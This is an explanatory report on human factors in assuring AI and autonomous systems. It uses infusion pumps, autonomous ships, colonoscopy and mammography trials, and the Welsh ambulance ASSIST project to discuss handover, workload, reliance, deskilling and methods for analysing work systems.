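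Suppose the nurse used to go to the bedside every half hour, often just to adjust the pump, and now goes every two hours. On some of those half-hourly visits she would have noticed swelling around the line that carries the drug, or a patient who was beginning to wake. If such a problem starts at a random time between evenly spaced visits, the average delay before she finds it is half the interval. That delay rises from 15 minutes to an hour, even if the pump controls blood pressure perfectly throughout.

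The longer gaps are not inevitable. The nurse could use the time she saves to watch the patient more carefully or help a colleague check a syringe. Whether she does depends largely on the organisation. If the manager sees that the pumps need less attention and gives each nurse another patient, the spare time disappears. A safety case that assumed the old staffing level would then be wrong, even if the software had not changed.

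Closed doors also matter more. When nurses went into a room often, the door only slowed them down a little, but now they rely on hearing an alarm through it. The relationship between doctors and nurses also changes, because the doctor now orders a pressure rather than a dose. At the end of a shift, a nurse used to tell the next one that she had turned the drug up twice since midnight. Now she may not know how the dose has changed unless she checks the pump's history.

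The hospital can guard against some of these changes by requiring bedside checks at fixed times, whatever the pump is doing. The assurer should then find out whether nurses make these checks on a busy night. She should also compare the new arrangement with the old one, including its dosing errors, because an imperfect pump may still be safer than frequent manual adjustment by tired people.

### From the ward to a cargo ship

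Preston and colleagues recommend studying the work system outside healthcare too, but only one of their 22 projects used SEIPS, and it was on the Welsh ambulance service. There is some reason to expect the model to work in other sectors, because the balance theory behind its elements was about jobs in general. The model's outcomes came from research on medical care and probably need more revision than its elements.

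An autonomous cargo ship makes a reasonable test.

| Part of the model | On a ward | On the ship |
|---|---|---|
| People | Patients, relatives and staff | Crew, operators ashore, dock workers and people on other vessels |
| Tasks | Treating and caring for patients | Navigating, keeping a lookout, mooring, maintaining the ship and handling cargo |
| Tools and technology | Pumps, monitors and records | Engines, radar, communications and mooring equipment |
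| AI | Software that sets a dose | Software that plans and steers the course |
| Organisation | Usually one hospital | Owner, operator and shore centre, which may be different companies |
| Physical environment | Rooms and corridors | Bridge, deck, quay, control room ashore and the sea |
| External environment | Regulators and suppliers | Maritime law, ports, weather services and cargo owners |
| Outcomes | Health of patients and well-being of staff | Safety of everyone nearby, well-being of workers, condition of the cargo and harm to the sea |

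Most of the model's elements still apply, but some need to be split. A hospital team works mainly in one building, while the operator ashore and the crew aboard have different physical environments. An operator in a quiet control room cannot feel the deck move or smell smoke. A single entry for "physical environment" would suggest that both groups have the same information.

Organisation is harder to separate from the external environment. If the shipping company hires another firm to run its shore centre, the people supervising the ship are outside the company but clearly part of the work. One of the York programme's projects studied the legal position of seafarers on board and in remote control centres, which shows that even employment and responsibility need to be redefined. The assurer can map the ship, the port and the shore centre separately, then examine the handovers between them,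 much as an analyst using SEIPS 3.0 follows a patient from one place of care to the next.

The patient has no good equivalent on a cargo ship. In healthcare, the patient receives the service and is also the person mistakes are most likely to injure. At sea, the service is for the cargo owner, who is in no physical danger. The people at risk include crews of fishing boats, who have no contract with the ship and may not know that it is autonomous. An analyst who replaced "patient" with "customer" would leave them out, and might also overlook pollution, because environmental harm is not among the usual outcomes in SEIPS.

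A voyage can also have consequences unrelated to the ship's own work. Masters have a legal duty to help people in distress at sea, and a ship without a crew may be unable to lift anybody out of the water. Moving the crew ashore could therefore protect them while making the sea somewhat less safe for others. The assurer would miss that added risk if she counted only accidents involving the ship.

For problems that extend beyond one ship, Xu and Gao make the useful proposal of analysing AI at four levels: the individual system of people and AI, the organisation, the ecosystem of several such systems, and society. They argue that designing each system well cannot guarantee that the whole ecosystem is safe. For example, two autonomous ships from different makers might each avoid ordinary vessels reliably but respond badly to one another. Each might slow down to let the other pass, and then both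 might speed up. Two human officers could resolve this by radio. If the ships' software has no equivalent way to coordinate, separate work-system maps of the two vessels might not reveal the problem.

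## How autonomous technology changes people's work

Suppose a pump that sets its own dose gives a patient too much of a drug, and the nurse on duty does not correct it. Several different changes in her work could explain why:

- *Handover* is the passing of control between a machine and a person. The pump may have stopped adjusting the dose without her realising that the job was hers again.
- *Situation awareness* is a person's knowledge of what is going on and what is likely to happen next. She may have known that the dose was up to her, but not that the patient had started to bleed.
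- *Workload* is the demand that tasks make on a person's time and attention. She may have been busy with two other patients.
- *Over-reliance* means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. She may have seen the dose and assumed that the pump was right, or ignored its alarm because the last ten had been false.
- *Loss of skill* comes from lack of practice. After a year of automatic pumps, she may no longer be able to judge a dose herself.
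- *Relations between people* may have changed. The doctor may no longer discuss the patient with her at the bedside.
- *Responsibility* may be unclear. She and the doctor may each have thought that the other was answerable for the dose.

An assurer has to separate these effects because they need different remedies. A louder alarm might solve a handover problem, but it would not help a nurse who is out of practice, and it could make things worse for one who is already overloaded.

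### Old problems and new ones

Most of these effects predate machine learning, and accidents with highly automated transport made several of them familiar decades ago. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Designers automate the parts of a job they understand well and leave the rest, often the hardest parts, to operators. Operators then do so little of the job that they get no practice for the moments when they are most needed.

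Britain's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF) applied this experience to AI in a 2021 white paper, *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI*, written by a team led by Mark Sujan. It sets out eight principles. In the University of York's *A systems perspective of AI in healthcare*, Sujan explains that some of them are well understood from automation since the 1970s, such as workload. Others are becoming more complex because of AI, such as situation awareness, and others are new or more relevant, such as relations between staff and patients. The other entries in the last column below are inferences from experience with earlier machines.

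| Principle | What an assurer can ask | Old or new |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Does the design help people to know what is going on? | Old, but the AI now has to keep track of the situation too and communicate what it detects |
| Workload | Where does the AI add work as well as remove it? | Old |
| Automation bias | What stops people from relying on the AI uncritically? | Old |
| Explanation and trust | Can users find out why the AI did something? | Old, but harder when the behaviour comes from data |
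| Human-AI teaming | Does the AI support a shared understanding within the team? | Mostly new |
| Training | Can people keep up their skills, and do they know roughly how the AI works? | Old for skills, partly new for understanding |
| Relations between staff and patients | Will staff spend more of their time away from patients? | New, or more important than before |
| Ethical issues | Is the AI fair, and does it respect privacy and autonomy? | Old in medicine, with a new source of bias in training data |

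The white paper's stated aim was to start a conversation, and it is not a how-to guide. An assurer can use its principles to decide what to ask, but they do not define how much extra workload would be too much. Handover and responsibility have no separate principles, but handover fits reasonably well under teaming and responsibility under ethics.

### Handover and situation awareness

A person can take over safely only if she can notice, understand and act in the time available. Alarms can help her notice sooner and good controls can help her act faster, but understanding is harder to speed up. When an alarm calls a navigator to the screen, she first has to work out that the fishing boat ahead changed course two minutes ago, which she would already know if she had been steering all along. Investigators of the Tempe crash allowed two to four seconds for a reaction even from a driver who was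 already watching the road.

*Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022) uses a scenario about insulin in intensive care that shows how handovers change with the level of automation. With a manual pump, the nurse checks about 70 pieces of information before starting the infusion, then reviews the patient's blood sugar and adjusts the rate. An automated pump does the checks by barcode and programs itself. It calls on the nurse only if something in the records, such as a steroid prescription, could make the usual protocol ineffective. An autonomous pump also chooses the protocol and keeps adjusting the rate in response to the patient's blood sugar, within fixed limits.

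The rule for calling the nurse is sensible, but it depends on up-to-date records. If a colleague gave the patient steroids an hour ago and has not entered them yet, the pump will not call anybody. When it does call, the patient is likely to be a difficult case, and the nurse has not been adjusting the insulin herself. This is one of Bainbridge's ironies of automation. *Human factors challenges for the safe use of artificial intelligence* (Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, 2019) identified handover between clinicians and AI systems as a likely difficulty, along with situation awareness.

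At sea, the closest evidence is about pilots, the navigators with local knowledge who traditionally board a ship to guide it into port. Some ports are exploring whether pilots could do this from land. In *From ship to shore*, Sharma, Praetorius and colleagues (2025) interviewed six pilots training for remote work at a Scandinavian port. The pilots described cognitive challenges in working from a shore station, which the researchers think could also be risks when autonomous ships are controlled remotely.

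Six interviews can reveal a difficulty but not how often it leads to a mistake, and the study did not compare the pilots' performance ashore and on board. Autonomous ships probably pose a harder problem. A remote pilot guides one ship and follows it throughout, whereas someone supervising several autonomous ships may suddenly have to deal with one she has paid no attention to for an hour.

### Workload

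Remote supervision also shows why average workload is a poor measure. Suppose an operator supervises three ships, each of which independently needs her full attention 5 per cent of the time. On average, she is busy about 14 per cent of the time. But when one ship needs her, the chance that at least one of the other two needs her too is 1 − 0.95², or about 10 per cent. If the ships sail in the same waters, fog could affect all of them at once, and the real figure would be much higher.

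Under the Norwegian plan, passing some of the ships to a second shore crew would relieve the first operator but add a handover to people who have not been following events. An assurer who tested the operator's workload and the second crew's skills separately might never test the handover, which would happen only in difficult conditions.

AI can also add routine work. CIEHF describes what happened when clinics in Thailand began using a Google Health system that checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. In earlier tests on stored images, it had been about as accurate as specialists. In the clinics, differences in lighting affected the photographs, and the system rejected many for poor quality even though human readers could have used them. Staff retook the pictures, sometimes several times, while patients waited. Some patients got referrals they did not need because the system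 could not process their images, and a slow internet connection could cause a long backlog.

These observations have some credibility because Google's own researchers made them and the company had little to gain from reporting them. The case shows how an accurate system can increase workload, but the white paper does not quantify the increase, and the case does not show whether the clinics could have avoided it with better lamps.

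### Over-reliance and under-reliance

People who check a machine that is nearly always right rarely find errors, so they gradually check less. This is a fairly reasonable response to experience, not necessarily carelessness. But if a machine often gives false alarms, people learn to ignore it even when it is right. A developer who corrects one of these problems can therefore make the other worse.

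Researchers can estimate how well people handle this by comparing how people alone, AI alone, and both together perform on the same task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 such experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, and published an update about generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). The figures below are Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction. A positive value means the combination did better. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

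| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI | 420 papers on generative AI |
| Combination compared with people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Combination compared with the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The gap varied greatly between experiments. In the 2024 analysis, the combination did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54).

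Two tasks in the 2024 analysis, which used the same interface and equally accurate AI, suggest a reason. When participants looked for fake hotel reviews, they were right 55 per cent of the time alone, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 69 per cent. When they classified images of birds, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. Compared with the AI alone, adding people therefore lowered accuracy by about four percentage points for hotel reviews and raised it by about 17 for birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine. If so, human review provides the least protection in tasks where AI outperforms people, which are the tasks organisations have the best reasons to automate.

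The averages don't measure safety. An operator who introduces four harmless errors and catches one fatal one would lower the average score but may be well worth having. Many of the experiments also tested crowdworkers or students on artificial tasks. In the 2026 analysis, only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone. For the same analysis, AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two analyses found the same pattern in almost entirely different studies.

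The white paper recommends explanations and training to protect against uncritical reliance, but the evidence for both is mixed. In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people improved more when the AI gave explanations, but Vaccaro and colleagues call this kind of comparison exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ in other ways too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which wrong advice from a model still misled physicians who had been trained in AI literacy. It also describes a trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic cases, against 74 per cent without it, although the model alone scored 92 per cent. This looks more like under-reliance, since the physicians gained almost nothing from a tool that scored much higher than they did.

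### Loss of skill

Colonoscopy has become the main test of whether people lose skills when they work with AI. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while software marks suspicious areas on the screen. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, the software raised the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of how well doctors performed colonoscopies without AI software once they had become used to it. Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, reports that the data covered September 2021 to March 2022 and came from four Polish centres, which introduced the software in late 2021. Experienced endoscopists continued to do some examinations without it. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service, reports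 that the detection rate in unassisted examinations fell from 28.4 per cent before the software was introduced to 22.4 per cent afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A fall of a fifth within a few months is alarming, but the study was observational. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the mix of patients or the number of examinations per day. The doctors may also not have lost any ability. They may have become used to working with a marker on the screen and searched less actively when it was missing, and they might recover the habit of active searching quickly.

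Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested how endoscopists perform after AI software is removed. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists carried out 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which is easier to record than adenomas because it needs no laboratory result.

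| | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced group found more polyps with the software. Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before getting it. The less experienced group's rise from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent between those periods was not significant, and it nearly disappeared once the researchers allowed for which doctor did each examination, so they found no lasting improvement.

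The Norwegian trial does not refute the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when they did their unassisted examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any loss may therefore be temporary. The trial may also have missed a loss, since the confidence interval for the experienced group would allow a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. That group did no better with the software, so its members may not have relied on it much. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a Japanese-led study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection did not decline over three years, though doctors may improve for other reasons over so long a period.

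For an assurer, a temporary loss of skill can matter as much as a permanent one, because if the software fails, the doctor who takes over will have been using it only hours earlier. A safety case that relies on staff to carry on by hand needs evidence of how well they work without the software soon after using it. The Polish study's design is much closer to that situation than the Norwegian study's.

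### Relations between people

Sujan writes on York's page that a nurse checking an infusion pump also finds out how the patient is really feeling, which patients and staff consider very important. Similarly, people in other workplaces exchange a good deal of information while doing a task together, and they lose this exchange when technology removes the shared task.

The evidence for this effect is mainly people's expectations. For a 2022 study, Sujan and White's team interviewed four patients, 13 hospital staff, five developers and four regulators about the imagined insulin pump. Some people in every group thought AI could reduce errors, for example because it does not get tired or distracted. Sujan and colleagues considered it too simple to say that automation removes human error, given accidents in other industries. They concluded that those industries offer useful lessons, but that AI's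 effect on relations between patients and clinicians needs more attention than it gets.

One patient said people would accept the technology because they trust the National Health Service: "the brand has said this is okay". Such trust is convenient for a hospital, but it removes a check, because a patient who would ask a nurse why his dose has changed may not think to question a machine that the hospital has approved. No nurse or patient in the study had used the pump, so the interviews are better evidence of what to look for than of what will happen.

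### Redesigning the reading of mammograms

The best evidence that AI can improve work on a large scale comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading or to AI-supported reading, in which software first gave each examination a risk score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist then read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

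Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent and raised the number of cancers found by 29 per cent. Sánchez gives the detection rates as 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. If the reduction in workload came entirely from dropping second readings, about 12 per cent of the examinations were still read twice.

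The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers missed at screening and diagnosed before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or 82 cases against 93. The ratio was 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20 per cent worse, and it did, though the upper end of the interval is close to that limit. It did not show that AI reduced interval cancers, because a difference of 11 cases could easily be chance. Screening with AI did find a larger share of all cancers, 80.5 per cent against 73.8, and did not wrongly recall more women.

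There is some disagreement about the value of finding the additional cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* says they suggest a benefit rather than overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths. The results support his caution. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, when treatment might have been harder, but some might never have caused harm.

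Even so, MASAI is a serious counterexample to the idea that people and AI generally work badly together. It may have succeeded partly because the designers changed the work instead of just adding a second opinion. The software's output determined which images got more of the radiologists' attention, and a radiologist still looked at every image. This fits the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work. But MASAI cannot prove that the division of work was responsible, because the radiologists in the AI group also saw the software's marks.

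The redesign also made the number of readers depend on the software's score. In Norwegian data, 87.1 per cent of the cancers found by screening scored 10 on the version of the software used in MASAI. Under the MASAI rules, the other 12.9 per cent would have had only one reader. With a newer version, the share scoring 10 rose to 93.5 per cent. An update can therefore change who looks at which women's images, even if no one alters the procedure. Two years of good results cannot show whether radiologists who work this way for a decade will still be good single readers.

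### "A human in the loop"

Developers often answer concerns about an autonomous system by pointing out that a person supervises it and can intervene. In a safety case, this claim, like any other, needs evidence: in this case, that the person will notice when the machine goes wrong and correct it in time, often enough for the risk to be acceptable. Having a person in the room or a stop button provides only a small part of that evidence.

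Suppose software misses 10 dangerous cases in 100, and a person working alone misses 20. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 2 cases in 100. But if the person sees the software's all-clear first and is reassured by it, they might miss 7 of the 10 cases the software missed. Together they would then miss 7 cases in 100, more than three times as many. Sánchez's review includes experiments of roughly this kind with medical images, in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong or the AI had missed a cancer. He rates this evidence cautiously because it comes from single or limited studies, but it is enough to show that independence shouldn't be assumed.

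An assurer needs to know how often people catch the machine's mistakes, and good average performance does not show this. It is hard to measure in a good system because mistakes are rare. To be 95 per cent confident that operators catch at least 95 per cent of failures, an assurer would need to see them catch 59 in a row, since 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. If the machine fails once in 1,000 cases, it would take about 59,000 cases of ordinary use to see 59 failures. Planting failures in a simulator is quicker, but people who know they are being tested watch more carefully than they do on a quiet night. Airport security services deal with this by inserting images of fake weapons into screeners' normal work. A hospital ward may be able to do something similar with images, but hardly with a live infusion.

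To intervene, the operator also needs information about what is wrong, enough time, the skill to do better than the machine, and the authority to overrule it. If any of these is missing, she cannot provide the protection that the safety case attributes to her. People may still blame her, because she was on the rota and, according to the procedure, in charge.

In *Toward an Ecologically Valid Conceptual Framework for the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Choudhury (2022) argues that clinicians are answerable if they follow an AI's advice and it harms the patient, but also if they depart from standard protocol. Their safest course is to follow the AI only when it agrees with both the protocol and their own judgement, in which case it adds nothing. Unclear responsibility can therefore cause under-reliance. In Choudhury's survey of 265 practising clinicians in the United States, the lack of accountability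 for AI was a significant obstacle to its adoption. The survey recorded clinicians' stated reluctance, not their behaviour with a working system.

Some respondents wanted manufacturers to take full responsibility for bad decisions, and others wanted patients to sign waivers. Waivers would protect clinicians by leaving the loss with the patient, who has the least control over the software. Making manufacturers responsible is better when the product is at fault, but it does not help much when the hospital has given one nurse too many patients to watch.

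The same problem could arise at sea, because the master remains responsible for an autonomous ship even when he is ashore. If the connection fails, he has to answer for a ship that he can neither see nor steer. Whatever his legal duty of oversight, an assurer can ask what he could do in the first minute after losing contact. If he could do nothing, the safety case has to rely on the ship's behaviour in that minute, and the people who can change that behaviour are its designers and owners.

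## Methods for describing the work system

Before an assurer can judge what a master ashore could do in the first minute after losing contact with a ship, she needs to know what masters and crews do aboard such ships today, including things they would not think to mention. She likewise needs to know how a hospital ward works before a pump takes over dosing. Analysts usually build this description in stages and return to an earlier stage when something surprises them.

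| Step | What the analyst does | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the boundary | Writes down the claim and decides which people, places and hours matter to it | A list of what is in and what is out, with reasons |
| Reading documents | Collects procedures, rotas, manuals and incident reports | An account of work-as-imagined |
| Observation | Follows people through ordinary shifts | Field notes on what happened, where and with what equipment |
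| Interviews | Asks about reasons, rare events and workarounds | Transcripts, sorted by topic |
| Task analysis | Breaks the work into steps | A sequence that shows who does each step and what they need to know |
| Checking | Takes the draft back to the people who do the work | Corrections, and a record of any remaining disagreement |

### Choosing the boundary

If an element belongs inside the boundary whenever a plausible change in it could make the claim false, the analyst has to start with the claim. For example, software might listen to emergency calls and warn the operator when a patient may be in cardiac arrest. The analyst may need to include only the caller, the phone line, the software and the operator's desk if the claim is that the operator will see a warning within a minute. For a claim that patients will be resuscitated sooner, she also has to include bystanders, who may be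 too frail to give chest compressions, and ambulance crews, who may be busy elsewhere.

"A hospital" is too broad a setting for most claims. The University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* points out that surgery and the hospital pharmacy are different environments. Its companion page, *1.1.3 Defining the operating environment*, advises developers to base operating scenarios on work-as-done. It gives the example of an autonomous infusion pump, which will still need a nurse when a patient unexpectedly gets worse.

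No analyst can list everything that might matter. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* notes that a complete definition of the context could be intractable for a system in a complex, open environment, even though such systems need a good definition more than others do, because there may be nobody there to handle the unexpected. In practice, the analyst guesses the first boundary and corrects it after a few visits.

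### Watching, asking and checking

Documents are the easiest source to obtain but the least reliable guide to what people do. Observation shows what people do but seldom why, and it rarely catches unusual events. Interviews can cover both the reasons and the unusual events, but people forget to mention what they do automatically. An analyst who relies on just one of these sources will leave predictable gaps in the description.

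For *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* (Georgadarellis, Benjamin and colleagues, 2026), an engineer followed nurses around a large teaching hospital in New England, asked short questions when they were not with patients, and encouraged them to think aloud. Her notes on how a nurse starts an intravenous line amount to a small task analysis, listing ten actions from putting on gloves to taking off the tourniquet. One of these actions, waving a hand over the swabbed skin to dry it, is probably not in any written procedure.

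When several people share a task, analysts often draw a swim-lane diagram. Each role has its own lane, the steps run from left to right, and every line that crosses lanes is a handover. In *Assessing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of a New System in Clinical Workflows*, Park, Ock and colleagues (2026) used one at a hospital in Seoul before the wider introduction of software that recommends how much blood to order for chest surgery. They brought together 14 doctors, nurses and blood bank staff in two groups, gave them printed diagrams of the transfusion process, and had them sort their comments on sticky notes.

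The groups described both current problems and ones they expected. One participant said that staff routinely prescribed three units of red cells even for patients who turned out to need none. Participants thought the software could reduce such habits, but they worried about having to verify its advice, about emergencies it had not anticipated, and about bottlenecks between the wards and the blood bank. Park and colleagues condensed these points into 61 main ideas, 21 about existing practice and 40 about the new system. Separating the two is good practice because staff know existing practice from experience but are only predicting how the new system will work.

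Park and colleagues then emailed their findings to the participants and to three clinicians at other hospitals, who added no new ideas. This check is useful but fairly weak, because a busy surgeon may approve a document she has skimmed. Asking her where the diagram would be wrong on a bad night would probably produce more corrections than asking whether it is accurate.

### The seven SEIPS 101 tools

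Richard Holden and Pascale Carayon published seven tools with SEIPS 101. An analyst can fill in most of them on a sheet of paper.

| Tool | What it records |
|---|---|
| PETT scan | What helps and what hinders the work, under people, environments, tools and tasks |
| People map | Who is involved and how they are connected |
| Tasks matrix | Each task, who does it, how, and for what purpose |
| Tools matrix | Each tool, who uses it, for what, and how usable it is |
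| Outcomes matrix | The results that matter, and to whom |
| Journey map | What happens to a person over time and from place to place |
| Interactions diagram | Which parts of the work system affect one another in a particular case |

The PETT scan usually comes first. *Understanding and measuring workplace violence in healthcare* describes it as a checklist, which the project's Canadian team filled in with key stakeholders. The other methods are more detailed, and some are most useful in combination. In *Using human factors principles to redesign a 3D lab workflow*, a tasks matrix showed that one manager was responsible for moving every project forward while the pandemic was increasing the lab's workload. A tools matrix showed that most of the lab's other members could learn the skills this required, which suggested a way to remove the bottleneck.

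Analysts also adapt the tools. *Modeling anesthesia medication delivery using the SEIPS 101 tools* merges two matrices into one, with a tick wherever an anaesthetic task requires a tool. An assurer could use such a grid to see which tasks would stop if one device failed. The paper's advice that there is no "one right way" to model a system is sensible, but it means that two competent analysts may produce different models of the same ward.

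### A scan of nurses' work

The New England study is a good example of a PETT scan because it gives field notes to support its entries. The observer spent 53 hours over 16 sessions in the emergency department, intensive care, the areas where patients wait before surgery and recover afterwards, and a general ward. The team had planned to look at both opportunities for robots and barriers to them, but the notes contained few references to robots and many barriers, so they analysed only the barriers. They found 78 and grouped them into 20 themes.

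Here is a small part of the scan. The last column adds inferences about a robot that fetches supplies.

| Element | What the observer saw or heard | What it could mean for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| People: patients | A patient asked for a walker, then wanted a wheelchair halfway to the toilet | A request may change while the robot is carrying it out |
| People: staff | The emergency department spent $23,000 on tethering cables together, and within about two weeks nurses had cut many of them free with surgical shears | Staff will override a safeguard that delays care |
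| Environment | A full rubbish bag stood in a doorway and gloves lay on the floor | A route that was clear on the map may be blocked |
| Environment | A nurse searched a supply closet for 5 to 10 minutes without finding the part she wanted | The robot may have nothing to fetch, or may not recognise the name she uses |
| Tools | The wireless network did not reach the corners of the emergency department | The robot may lose contact where people need it |
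| Tasks | A nurse preparing for a new patient copied information from the computer onto paper | Her latest plans may exist only on paper, where the robot's software cannot find them |

The cables are perhaps the most instructive entry. An assurer who read the department's records would have found a purchase that solved the problem of missing cables. A nurse educator explained that nurses put their own patient first, even when this makes things harder for other nurses. A robot shared between two wards could go missing in the same way.

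Georgadarellis and colleagues conclude that present-day robots suit background jobs better than bedside care. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test a robot on a ward, and they looked for barriers rather than for things that might help. They also did not rank the barriers by frequency or potential harm. The published themes sort barriers by work-system element, so readers have to work out that poor wireless coverage matters more in a crowded department where nobody has time to rescue a stranded robot.

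The observation also had limits. Unit leaders helped choose whom the engineer followed, and nurses may have behaved differently in front of her. All the sessions were on day shifts, so a hospital that wanted to run robots at night would need to observe how the work changes with fewer staff, darker corridors and no manager nearby.

Even so, a description like this provides a baseline, which enthusiastic claims about hospital robots often lack. Georgadarellis and colleagues mention a pilot in which Moxi, a delivery robot, brought medicines four times faster than before, but the earlier delivery time came from staff anecdotes. Unless someone timed the porters, we cannot say with much confidence that the robot is quicker.

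### People maps

A people map shows who is involved in the work and how they are connected. In the anaesthesia paper, circles stand for members of the team and lines for their interactions and relationships. A map of the team is enough for studying an operation but often too narrow for assurance, because some of the people who determine whether a technology is safe are never in the operating room.

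The wider version is based on the work of Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, and his Swedish colleague Inge Svedung. Rasmussen pictured the control of risk as a stack of levels, with government at the top, then regulators and associations, the company, its managers, its staff and finally the hazardous work itself. Laws, budgets and instructions pass down the stack, and reports of what is really happening are supposed to pass back up. Accidents can develop when people at each level respond sensibly to their own pressures, such as a tight budget or a long queue, without seeing what people at other levels are doing. Rasmussen and Svedung used maps of the actors at each level to show who had contributed to an accident and who might prevent the next one.

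Preston and colleagues cite this work in connection with the people map that ASSIST, the Welsh ambulance project, drew up. They recommend similar maps to other projects as a way of making sure that developers hear from everyone who uses a technology or has a stake in it. A sketch for software that listens to emergency calls, which is not ASSIST's own map, might look like this:

| Level | Actors |
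|---|---|
| Government | Ministers who fund the service |
| Regulators and associations | Bodies that set safety standards for health software; the paramedics' professional body |
| Company | The ambulance service; the software's developer |
| Management | Call centre managers, risk managers, IT and training staff |
| Staff | Call operators, paramedics, the critical care hub |
| The work itself | The caller, the patient and any bystanders |

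A map of the call centre alone would leave out the critical care hub. According to *Algorithmic Assist*, a page from Wales's Emergency Medical Retrieval and Transfer Service, two experienced members of staff at the hub monitor every emergency call in the country and pick out the few patients who need a specialist team. They work for a different service from the call operators, but they might have many more records to examine if new software marked many more calls as possible cardiac arrests.

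A people map does not show how much influence each person has. A call operator and a minister each get one entry, although only the minister can change the budget. The analyst can use the map as a list of people to talk to, but must still decide whose objections should stop the project.

### ASSIST and the emergency call

*Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and Habli, 2022) sets out the plan for ASSIST. Around 60,000 people a year in the United Kingdom have a cardiac arrest outside hospital. Each minute of delay in defibrillation cuts the chance of survival by about 10 per cent. Call operators fail to recognise roughly a quarter of these arrests, because the signs can be subtle and the only witness may be a frightened relative on the phone.

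The software came from Corti, a Danish company. One part turns speech into language that a computer can process, and another looks for signs of cardiac arrest. Corti trained it on past calls that people had labelled, and combined the result with clinical guidelines. During a call it guides the operator's questions, adds important cues to the call history and flags a possible arrest, but the operator makes the final decision.

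Studies in Denmark and Sweden had found that the software recognised more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did, though it also raised slightly more false alarms in the Danish study. But when Danish dispatchers used it in live calls, they did not recognise arrests significantly better than dispatchers without it, even though the software alone did. That trial measured accuracy and speed but did not investigate why the software helped so little, which required studying the dispatchers' work.

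The Welsh Ambulance Service covers about three million people and takes more than half a million calls a year, some of them in Welsh. In 2022 the Corti software had versions for American and Australian English, Danish and Swedish, and a British English version was being tested. Because few callers report a cardiac arrest in Welsh, the software would have little data to learn the language from. Sujan and colleagues therefore required the developer to provide an argument and evidence that it could handle such calls, which tests in English could not have shown.

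The researchers planned 15 to 20 interviews with call operators, paramedics, managers, IT staff, risk managers and educators, by telephone because of the pandemic. They intended to ask how the AI might change working practices, how much it should decide, what training people would need, what would affect their confidence in its safety, how the service should investigate incidents, and what might help or hinder adoption. According to Preston and colleagues, the team also observed the work, then used the six elements of SEIPS to organise what it had learned about the setting and its interactions.

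The University of York's *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)* reports that the interviews helped to define the software's operating domain and the safety requirements for the clinical system as a whole. According to the protocol, the team planned to refine these requirements into more concrete ones for the machine-learned parts and the screen. Preston and colleagues add that the analysis supported recommendations for using the AI from a systems perspective.

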